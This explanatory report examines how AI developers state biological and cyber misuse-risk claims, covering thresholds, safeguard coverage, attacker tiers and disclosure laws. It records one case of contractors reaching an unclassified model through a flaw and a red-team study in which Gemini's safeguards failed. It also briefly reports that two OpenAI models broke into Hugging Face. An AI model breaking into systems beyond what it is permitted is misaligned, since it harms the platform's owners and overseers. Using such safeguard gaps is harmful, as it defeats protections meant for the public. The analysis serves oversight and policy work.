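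After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Claude Mythos Preview, with no blocking by biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took weights or customer data. A claim during those two weeks that only approved users could reach Mythos Preview would still have been false, even if Anthropic had believed it.

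Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, and says it did so partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival, which could mean that other companies have better coverage or that they haven't looked for gaps.

### Why the date and the surface belong in the claim

Safeguards can also change on purpose while the product's name stays the same. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, including many harmless ones, so that it could release the model for other uses while refining the classifier. On August 7, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Fable 5 would now help people interpret lab results or study biology, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design would still trigger the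 classifier. The claim that Fable 5 answers almost no biology questions, accurate at launch, was therefore false by mid-August.

The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier interrupts people, not how much protection remains. If 20 of 10,000 blocked requests were dangerous (again, invented figures), removing 8,500 blocks could leave all 20 blocked or let all 20 through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no rate. A reader needs to know both the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks and the share of dangerous requests that it misses.

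"Blocked" also needs explaining, because Anthropic passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 5, which it considers less capable in biology. However, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on SecureBio's virology test, so the switch may not reduce capability much for some laboratory troubleshooting. In those cases the protection depends on what Opus 5 refuses to answer, so a claim about Fable 5's safeguards is partly about Opus 5's safeguards.

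Three weeks after the August change, Anthropic wrote that it was deploying Fable 5.1 with "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5", but did not specify whether it meant the June version or the August one. The system card is clearer on cybersecurity, where Anthropic compares Fable 5.1's false alarm rate with Fable 5's rate "at launch". Adding a date or version number to the sentence on biology would have made clear which safeguards Anthropic meant.

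The same model can also behave differently depending on where people use it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its claude.ai app, the app's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Businesses that build on the API can write their own instructions, so results from the app may make the API look safer than it is.

Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, tried to test Google's Gemini in the different places people can use it. The abstract mentions four access environments, but the paper describes conversations in only three of them: one in the AI Mode of Google's search page without logging in, one in the mobile app, and two in AI Studio, a tool for developers. Richter rated the AI Mode and mobile app conversations high in severity, and the two AI Studio conversations low and medium.

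The study can't show that Google protects its consumer products less well than its developer tool, because each conversation was about a different dangerous subject, with a different pretext and between 8 and 19 prompts. Richter had each conversation only once, and then asked Gemini's own browser agent to confirm the findings, which does little to verify them independently. If Richter's account is accurate, safeguards failed at least once on each of the three surfaces. The failure in AI Mode is especially worrying because there was no account for Google to ban.

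A fair comparison would send the same prompts to every surface on the same day, several times each, as Anthropic does on the three platforms it checks. The result could then support a claim like this one, in which the figures are invented:

*On October 1, 2026, our biology classifier (version 4) blocked 485 of 500 dangerous test requests in our app, 483 through our API and 484 on our cloud partners' platforms. It does not run for 300 vetted researchers, or in internal tools that 2,000 staff and contractors can use. We have not tested other companies' products that are built on our model.*

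Developers have good reason to withhold the names of particular tools and customers, since these could tell attackers where to look. The number of people outside the safeguards reveals much less. Anthropic published such numbers in February, but they left out about 50,000 contractors. Anyone checking a coverage claim should therefore start from the servers that run the model and trace everyone who can send requests to them, because a list of products will omit any access route the developer has forgotten.

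## Wording the verdict by attacker class or as one headline

After a developer has tested its model and traced where the safeguards run, it can publish its verdict as one headline, such as "the model does not cross our threshold", or as a tiered statement with a separate finding for each class of attacker. Developers mostly lead with the headline, and its meaning depends on how their frameworks define the thresholds that trigger stronger protections.

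### Three companies' thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The company's system cards call these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the nearest equivalents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

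| Threshold | Actor | Help that counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, a potentially catastrophic weapon | None stated |
| Anthropic CB-2 (July 2026) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Standing in for a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon, from design to deployment | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
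| OpenAI High (April 2025) | "Novice" actors | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical (April 2025) | An expert, or nobody | Enabling the expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the engineering or synthesis without a human | None in the definition |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 (September 2025) | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None in the definition; for cyberattacks, a world without generative AI |

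OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so the company can't argue that a model is below High because rival models already help novices just as much. It does consider rivals' behaviour elsewhere in its risk assessment. Anthropic's 2023 baseline for CB-2 has much the same effect, and both avoid the "boiling frog" problem of missing a gradual rise in risk.

CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's threshold look alike, and Anterola and colleagues think they are similar enough for a common minimum to be feasible in principle. They infer from Google DeepMind's phrase "low to medium resourced" that it means a similar level of expertise. That inference is weak, because someone with few resources can still be an expert. Help for a virologist with $10,000, for example, could count towards Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's, because the virologist is not a novice.

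The companies also differ in what they do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic treat their leading models as past the lower threshold as a precaution, whereas Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as not reaching its threshold. These verdicts alone don't show that Gemini was the weaker model in biology, because "we could not rule it out" and "we judge that it falls short" can both be true of the same model. A headline should therefore state which of the two judgments the company made.

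### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

According to its policy's dated history, Anthropic added a threshold in version 2.1 (March 31, 2025) for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. Version 3.0, a rewrite dated February 24, 2026, changed the threshold for novel weapons to significant help for threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It covered only weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19.

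Anthropic changed the wording again in version 3.3, on May 26, 2026. A model now crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The model would have to let a well-resourced team go from design through deployment without recruiting the world-leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred. Version 3.4 kept this definition.

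The February wording was about how much a model helps, while the May wording is about whether it replaces a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team has a 5% chance of developing a novel weapon on its own, 15% with the model, and 40% if it recruits the specialist instead. Then:

share of the specialist's contribution that the model replaces = (15 − 5) ÷ (40 − 5) ≈ 29%

Tripling the team's chance surely counts as significant help, so the model crosses the February threshold, but it doesn't cross the May threshold because it supplies less than a third of the help the specialist would.

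The May wording also doesn't cover a team that already has its specialist. If the model raised that team's chance from 40% to 60%, the gain would be twice that in the first case, but the model wouldn't have substituted for anyone. In its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about how much the model might speed up weapons development by actors who already have expertise.

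Anthropic had a decent reason to change the definition. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic had already written in April, in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, that "many models already" gave significant help if the old wording was taken literally. It thought that a literal reading missed the risks its policy was meant to address, and that it would probably revise the text. Nobody can use a threshold that every new model passes to decide when to act differently. The new definition is also easier to test, since a developer can check whether generalists using the model match specialists.

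In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments that a model fell short of the threshold would work equally well under either definition. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the change is a revision, as the policy's own changelog describes it, and that it makes the threshold "strictly harder" to pass. He doubts that a shortage of world-leading specialists is the only barrier that matters, and presumes a well-funded state would have some chance with a group of second-tier virologists.

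Mowshowitz is right that the new threshold is a revision. The old arguments carry over if "significantly help" always meant something like "replace a specialist", but few readers would have guessed that from the text. The new threshold is much harder to cross in the kind of help it requires, but calling it "strictly harder" goes slightly too far, because Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse.

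### The verdict on Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two weeks after the new wording took effect. In the system card, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and places the model near the border.

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold came from a planning exercise on crop disease, in which two of three generalist teams using the model beat all three specialist teams. Mythos 5 also outperformed every other model Anthropic tested at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble, and several experts said it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether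 the model's designs would work. It also gave less weight to impressive test scores, because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks.

In the same passage as the verdict, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel bioweapons and "materially increase their chances of success". Elsewhere it makes a similar statement, that the model without safeguards can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The passage's claim about expert teams doesn't contradict the verdict under the May definition, but it would be very hard to reconcile with a verdict of "not crossed" under the February one.

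| Definition in force | Help that counts | What the Mythos 5 evidence implies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes | Hard to rule out, since Anthropic could not confidently rule it out for the less capable Opus 4.6 |
| February 2026 | Significant help to, for example, expert-backed teams | Crossed on a plain reading, if the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
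| May 2026 | Substituting for a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Not crossed in Anthropic's judgement, but near the border |

Even the May definition is open to dispute. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5 does not replace "most forms of world-class human expertise", though it thinks replacement may now be possible in a few areas. But if a team lacks only one specialist, and that person's field is among those few, the model could be enough for that team while still failing to replace most experts. Anthropic can answer that the team must also get through every later stage, where the model's errors add up. It would have to publish which areas it meant to settle the dispute, which it has good reason not to do.

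The verdict made less difference to the safeguards than one might expect. For a model past CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It extended the protections anyway, with extra biology classifiers on Fable 5.

A verdict that the model had crossed CB-2 would have made more difference to how Anthropic measured up to its own advice. The policy recommends, for the industry as a whole, that the developer of a CB-2 model make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. In the Mythos 5 card, it concedes that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards. With a CB-2 verdict, Anthropic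 would have been reporting a model that fell short of its own recommendation. This doesn't show that it chose the verdict for that reason, and it disclosed the weakness in the card.

Confidence can also rise from one headline to the next without much new evidence. Anthropic's September summary of its findings on Mythos 5.1 said it had "determined" that the model does not cross CB-2. The summary described modest capability gains over Mythos 5 but did not repeat that the judgement was close. Red-teamers who had tried both models in biology rated the newer one as no better, which supports keeping the same verdict more than it supports stating a firmer one.

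### Putting thresholds on one scale

Anterola and colleagues, who work at Brown University and the French AI safety centre CeSIA, try to make companies' thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm. For each route of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

They subtract the harm expected without AI, add up the results across routes, and multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for open weights.

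A model as capable in cyber operations as Claude Mythos Preview would add an estimated $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it through an API. Nearly three-quarters of that harm would come from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, mostly by low-skilled attackers. To bring the total below a reference level of $1 billion, a vetting scheme would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 68). So a model could be unacceptable on a public API but acceptable under very strict vetting, and a single headline verdict on "the model" would be wrong in one of the two cases.

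There is little reason to trust the dollar figures. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative assumptions and leave out the benefits to defenders. They also take the $1 billion figure from a California law about single incidents, although their estimate is a total for a year. Their comparison of the texts is more useful. They find that OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks describe roughly the same harm, but that neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It left the question open in version 2.2 of its policy and dropped the category in version 3.0.

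Their main example, from April 2026, compares two models on a long simulated attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High and introduced the matching safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold to cross. The criticism of the policy is fair, but Anthropic released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a tighter restriction than many thresholds would have required. Without a threshold, outsiders couldn't have predicted that decision or held the company to it.

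Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum. A developer should add safeguards once its model's completion rate on this simulation, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. But any success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, and one in a thousand gives 0.0025%. Requiring the lower bound to exceed a higher threshold, such as 1%, would fix this, but someone would have to justify the choice of threshold.

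In biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. They sort actors into novices, semi-skilled people, expert teams and state programmes. They match CB-1, High and Google DeepMind's threshold to novices, and CB-2 and Critical to expert teams. They consider state programmes beyond the scope of both upper thresholds, so readers would learn very little about states from a verdict of "below every threshold". Their analysis of CB-2 uses the February wording, which Anthropic had replaced about two months before they published, and a comparison using the new wording might give a different result.

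### Rewriting "no meaningful uplift"

Take an invented closed model, Model X, whose developer wants to write that it "gives no meaningful uplift to people trying to make biological weapons". To turn this into a tiered statement, the developer would:

1. Define "meaningful". Here it means at least 5 percentage points more chance of finishing a harmless stand-in project than with web search and no AI.
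2. List the actors, and the ways each might reach the model.
3. Fill each cell only with evidence about that actor and that access, and write "not tested" where there is none.
4. Say what the confidence words mean. Here "high" means that the developer sees at least a 90% chance that a larger study would bear out the finding, "moderate" means 70–90%, and "low" means less.

Everything in the table is invented, and the tests ended in October 2026.

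| Actor | Public app and API, safeguards on | Stolen weights, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice:** one person, no laboratory training, $5,000, three months | **Finding:** meaningful uplift unlikely. **Evidence:** testers got past the classifiers in 3 of 200 attempts; no trial with novices. **Confidence:** moderate | **Finding:** no gain of 20 points or more; a gain of 5 not ruled out. **Evidence:** 9 of 60 finished a laboratory project with the model, 6 of 60 without. **Confidence:** high |
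| **Graduate:** one or two people with biology degrees, a shared laboratory, $20,000, six months | Not tested | **Finding:** better written plans; laboratory work not tested. **Evidence:** 40 graduates; plans scored 62 out of 100 with the model, 45 without. **Confidence:** moderate |
| **Expert team:** five specialists, own laboratory, $2 million, two years | Not tested | **Finding:** probably faster planning. **Evidence:** ratings by six experts, no comparison group. **Confidence:** low |
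| **State programme:** hundreds of staff, several laboratories, many years | Not tested | Not tested |

At most one of the eight cells, novices with the safeguards on, supports the original sentence. Even the laboratory trial doesn't support it for novices with the weights. The gain was 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 17, which excludes a very large effect but not a meaningful one.

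The developer shouldn't copy the finding about the classifiers down the first column, because a graduate can phrase a dangerous question as ordinary research, and the 200 attempts may not have included many questions like that. It also shouldn't read "not tested" as "no uplift". If the model speeds up an expert team's planning, it may well do the same for a state's scientists.

A headline that fits the table would be:

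*With its safeguards on, Model X is unlikely to give novices meaningful uplift. Without them, it helps biology graduates write better plans and probably speeds up expert teams. We have not tested whether it helps state programmes.*

### Headline or tiers?

A threshold fixed in advance gives a yes or no answer on whether to release a model, which eight findings with different levels of confidence don't. With GPT-5.5, for example, outsiders could check the trigger, the test result and the published response against each other. A company that published only a table could describe every danger honestly without committing to act on any of them.

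Readability is also a serious argument for the headline. Ministers and journalists will reduce a long table to one sentence even if the developer doesn't write one, and they may pick the most frightening or most comforting cell. The developer is better placed to write that sentence, provided it resists the temptation to pick the most comforting cell.

A table can also look more precise than its evidence justifies. Suppose each of eight findings has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are right is 0.9^8, or about 43%, so the table probably contains at least one error, and readers can't tell from the table where it is. In practice the errors may be correlated, since a tester who prompted the model badly would have underestimated how much it helps every kind of actor. Separate findings also require more participants. If a developer splits 240 participants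 among four kinds of actor instead of running one large comparison, each margin of error roughly doubles.

Separate verdicts for each attacker class can be overstated, just as a headline can. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to "already well-resourced actors" in producing novel weapons, or help novices enough to develop them. Below these judgements it gave one overall rating, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". This layout is good because it shows readers the basis for the rating. But the first judgement is a strong claim about actors whom nobody had tested, and in the same month the company said it could not confidently rule out that the model would help state programmes.

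The case for tiers is that an accurate headline can still reassure people about a danger the developer knows of. "Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2" is defensible under the definition in force, but someone who read only that sentence would not learn that Anthropic expected the model to raise expert teams' chances of success, or that a state might be able to steal it. A careful reader can discount a table that looks too precise because it shows the sample sizes, but can't infer the omitted findings from "not crossed".

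Developers should therefore publish both a verdict for each attacker class and a single headline, with a rule that connects them. For Model X, the rule might be that the developer strengthens its protections wherever meaningful uplift is likely or cannot be ruled out, for any actor with a realistic chance of getting the access in question. Under this rule, the novice trial gives the developer a reason to guard the weights, at least against thieves who might pass them on. The untested cells also count against the developer, because it cannot rule out uplift it has not measured. If "not tested" counted as a pass, a developer could get a reassuring headline by running fewer tests.

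## What the law makes developers disclose and lets them withhold

California and the European Union require large developers to write about misuse risk, and New York will from January 2027. None of the main laws on advanced AI models requires a developer to publish a table like the one for Model X. California's rules mostly cover documents the public can read, while the most detailed document in the European system goes to a regulator.

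| Regime | Who has to comply | Main documents | Who reads them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | The public | In force |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, if they choose this way of complying with the AI Act | Safety framework; Model Report | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | The Commission has had enforcement powers under the Act since August 2, 2026 |
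| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similar models, with extra duties for those with large revenues | Much the same as in California | The public and state regulators | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### California's two public documents

Under SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The company chooses the thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so it can write separate ones for novices and expert teams, as Anthropic does, or a single one that mentions no attacker. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days,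 so readers can see why it reworded an important threshold.

The other document is a transparency report, which developers must publish by the time they release a new model. Every developer above the computing threshold must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this is enough. The developer doesn't have to name the attacker it assumed, the baseline, the tools it gave the model or the safeguards it left on during the tests.

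The legislature's findings at the start of the act call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act mostly standardises a list of headings. One company could test undergraduates with a filtered chatbot, another could test virologists with a helpful-only model, and both could comply with summaries that omit who was tested and what kind of model they used.

SB 53 treats publishing a model's weights as deployment, so it covers open-weight developers. But a developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only the basic facts, however capable its model is. The act does not count giving outsiders a model as deployment if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. The platforms on which Anthropic's contractors used models without biological classifiers would probably qualify for this exception. Large developers must also assess the risks of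 using their models internally, but they send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them.

### A baseline inside a definition

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For weapons, the model has to contribute by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one. The phrase doesn't specify who receives the help. It plainly covers a model that coaches a novice as an expert would, but less clearly covers one that saves a team of virologists six months of routine work. That help might be more dangerous, even though the team could have done every step itself.

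The definition then excludes risks from information that the public can already find elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". The other source can't itself be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. This amounts to a baseline. Three invented answers show how it works:

- A model repeats a passage from a textbook. The developer can ignore the risk from that answer.
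- A model gives a fact that no human source has published, though three rival models also give it. The developer can't ignore this, because other AI models don't count as public sources.
- A model looks at a photograph of a user's failed experiment and works out what went wrong. This counts if the help is at expert level, since nobody has published that answer.

The baseline is therefore whatever the public can find without AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline and Anthropic's 2023 one, it stops a developer from excusing its model by pointing to a slightly weaker rival. Those two have fixed dates, but this one rises as people publish more, including papers they wrote with AI's help.

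The exclusion also depends on comparing pieces of information, which is different from measuring uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of finishing a project from 10% to 26%, and that 12 of those 16 points come from finding and explaining documents that were already public. A developer that read the exclusion broadly would count only the other 4 points. A critic could reply that a tailored plan drawn from a hundred scattered papers is not in a "substantially similar form" to the papers. The critic's reading seems stronger, but the act doesn't settle the question. The state's annual review of definitions may not settle it either, because it covers which models and developers fall under the act, not what counts as a catastrophic risk.

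The definition also has a gap for cyberattacks, which count only if the model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This covers a criminal who starts an AI agent and leaves it to run unsupervised, but probably not one who directs the agent closely through every stage. A developer could therefore leave a lot of ordinary AI-assisted hacking out of its assessment.

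SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, and this is the part of the law that bears most directly on how developers word misuse-risk claims. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company tested only novices and wrote that its model gives no meaningful uplift to anyone, the state's attorney general could argue that it misled people. The same company would be much safer writing "the model is below our threshold". Because the ban discourages overclaiming but not vagueness, a cautious lawyer might well make the claim vaguer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

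### The European Model Report

Providers can show compliance with the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice or by other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) covers "systemic risks", including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with large-scale cyberattacks.

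A company that follows the chapter sends the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. It has to give a "detailed justification" for considering the risks acceptable, and also the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. A useful entry might read like this (the example is invented):

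*Our justification fails if someone finds a way around the classifiers that takes less than 50 hours, if we let customers fine-tune the model, or if our tests prove to have understated what a graduate can do with it.*

If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company has grounds to update the report. With some exceptions, it also updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months. Listing such conditions would be good practice for public claims too, since a reader could check whether they have been met without repeating the tests.

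The Model Report covers many of the conditions that SB 53 leaves out. In it, the company describes each version of the model that is on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ. It gives the results of all relevant tests, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and human scores for comparison where applicable. It also compares the risk when safeguards are active with the risk from the fully elicited model, explains its assumptions about how people will use the model, and supplies at least five random samples from each relevant test.

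The attacker gets less attention. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the "misuse actors" in the company's risk scenarios. That should force the company to decide who those actors are, because testers can't match the skills of an unspecified person. But Samwald and colleagues don't list the attributes a scenario must include. The only human attacker they describe in numbers is someone trying to steal a model, whom they compare to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. A report could describe the thief in this much detail and still call the person who later uses the model "a malicious actor".

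The chapter also sets its own baseline, exempting a company from the security commitment for any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available as a free download. However, the baseline rises with every strong open release, and a model that is weaker overall might still be better at biology. A company relying on the exemption should therefore name the open model and show that its own model is also weaker in the dangerous ability in question.

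The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove material that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards, so it can omit the conditions under which the justification would fail.

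### How far EU enforcement has got

The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could therefore be fined $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

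So far, the known enforcement has consisted mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The regulator may lack the capacity to notice what is missing from even an unredacted report. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and checking one developer's claim about one model can take specialists weeks. Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

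### New York and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments made the act similar to SB 53 in many respects (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). For example, the definition of a large developer now depends on revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

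The New York act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that authority covers the contents of risk summaries, the department could require developers to name the attacker, access level and baseline without a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a transparency law for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

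A federal executive order of December 11, 2025, however, tells agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts. In 2026, the federal government has reviewed individual models largely through requests and negotiation. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic accepted reporting terms when the export controls on its models ended. These arrangements dealt more with who could use a model than with what its developer had to tell the public.

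They would also work badly for open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. CAISI has tested open models from Z.ai and Moonshot, but this doesn't oblige either company to publish tests of its own. The Chinese frameworks discussed earlier, from Shanghai AI Lab and from Concordia AI and Z.ai, are also guidance that developers can legally ignore.

### The argument for withholding

There are good reasons not to publish everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the details of biological tests into three tiers:

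| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Public | Research question, general methods, profile of the participants, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

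The Forum's case rests on two hazards. First, published details may help an attacker directly. A complete threat model might identify a dangerous agent, set out the stages of an attack and explain where people usually fail, which is close to an attack plan with the common mistakes corrected. Second, publicity may give someone an idea they wouldn't otherwise have had, which the Forum calls an attention hazard. The Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create either hazard.

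This is persuasive for the attack itself but much less so for the attacker's circumstances. The profile of the radicalised graduate researcher given earlier includes training, money, time and laboratory access, and nobody could build anything from it. The Forum itself puts the profile of a study's participants in the public tier. Companies already publish comparable facts when they define their thresholds, as Anthropic does for the well-resourced team in CB-2. A developer can therefore split most conditions into a part for everyone and a part for trusted readers:

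| Condition | Publish | Share only with trusted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, number of people, money, time, type of laboratory | Agent, target, stages of the attack |
| Access | Chat, API, fine-tuning, vetted access or weights | How an attacker could obtain restricted access |
| Tools and effort | Kinds of tool, hours, tokens, number of attempts | Prompts, fine-tuning data, hazardous test questions |
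| Safeguards | Which ones ran, test results, number of people outside them | Working jailbreaks, names of unprotected tools |
| Baseline | Year, and whether it includes other AI models | Usually nothing |

Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish how they had enhanced a model for testing (the third row), but too few agreed to put this in the public tier. The Forum suggests that developers might still publish the hours they spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. That would let a reader judge whether the effort resembled a novice's or a funded team's.

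Some of the experts also argued for more openness when a developer makes an "inability" claim, meaning a claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability. "No meaningful uplift" is such a claim. Their argument is strong because a company that says its model can't help attackers has less reason to fear that describing the tests will help them. Some test questions may be dangerous whatever the model scored, which justifies withholding the questions, but it doesn't justify withholding the profile of the people who answered them.

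Conversely, the Forum would let researchers keep most potentially harmful information private after a model crosses a threshold. This is understandable, but it lets readers infer results from what is withheld. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of a developer's 100 tests give alarming results. The developer withholds the details of all 20, and also of 20 reassuring tests for commercial reasons. Anyone who sees that a test's details are missing should then put the chance that its result was alarming at 50%, up from 20%. A developer can avoid this by deciding before the tests which details it will publish and sticking to that whatever the results, except where they reveal a weakness it hasn't yet fixed.

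### Redaction and attestation

SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must tell readers what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the original text for five years.

But these rules apply only to what a developer puts in the document. The act doesn't require an attacker profile, so a developer has to give readers an explanation if it includes one and blacks it out, but not if it leaves the profile out entirely. This makes omission easier for a company that wants to avoid awkward questions.

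Third-party attestation offers a way to keep details secret without asking readers to trust the developer alone. An independent reviewer reads the full documents and publicly confirms particular facts about them. An attestation could read as follows (again, an invented example):

*We read the complete threat model and the test records. The attacker is a team of up to five people with graduate training in biology and $50,000. The testers used at least as many tools and as much computing as such a team could afford. Nobody tested the model after fine-tuning.*

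This shows readers which attacker the verdict covers and the limits of the evidence, without revealing any agent or method. They would learn almost nothing from "An independent expert reviewed our assessment."

The EU Code generally requires evaluations by outsiders who don't depend on the company financially, and the company includes any available reports from them in its Model Report. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, subject to any confidentiality agreements. California requires the transparency report to state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not to include their conclusions as a separate item.

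California's SB 813 creates state-approved verification organisations, and its AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The criteria for approving the verification organisations are due by May 1, 2027.

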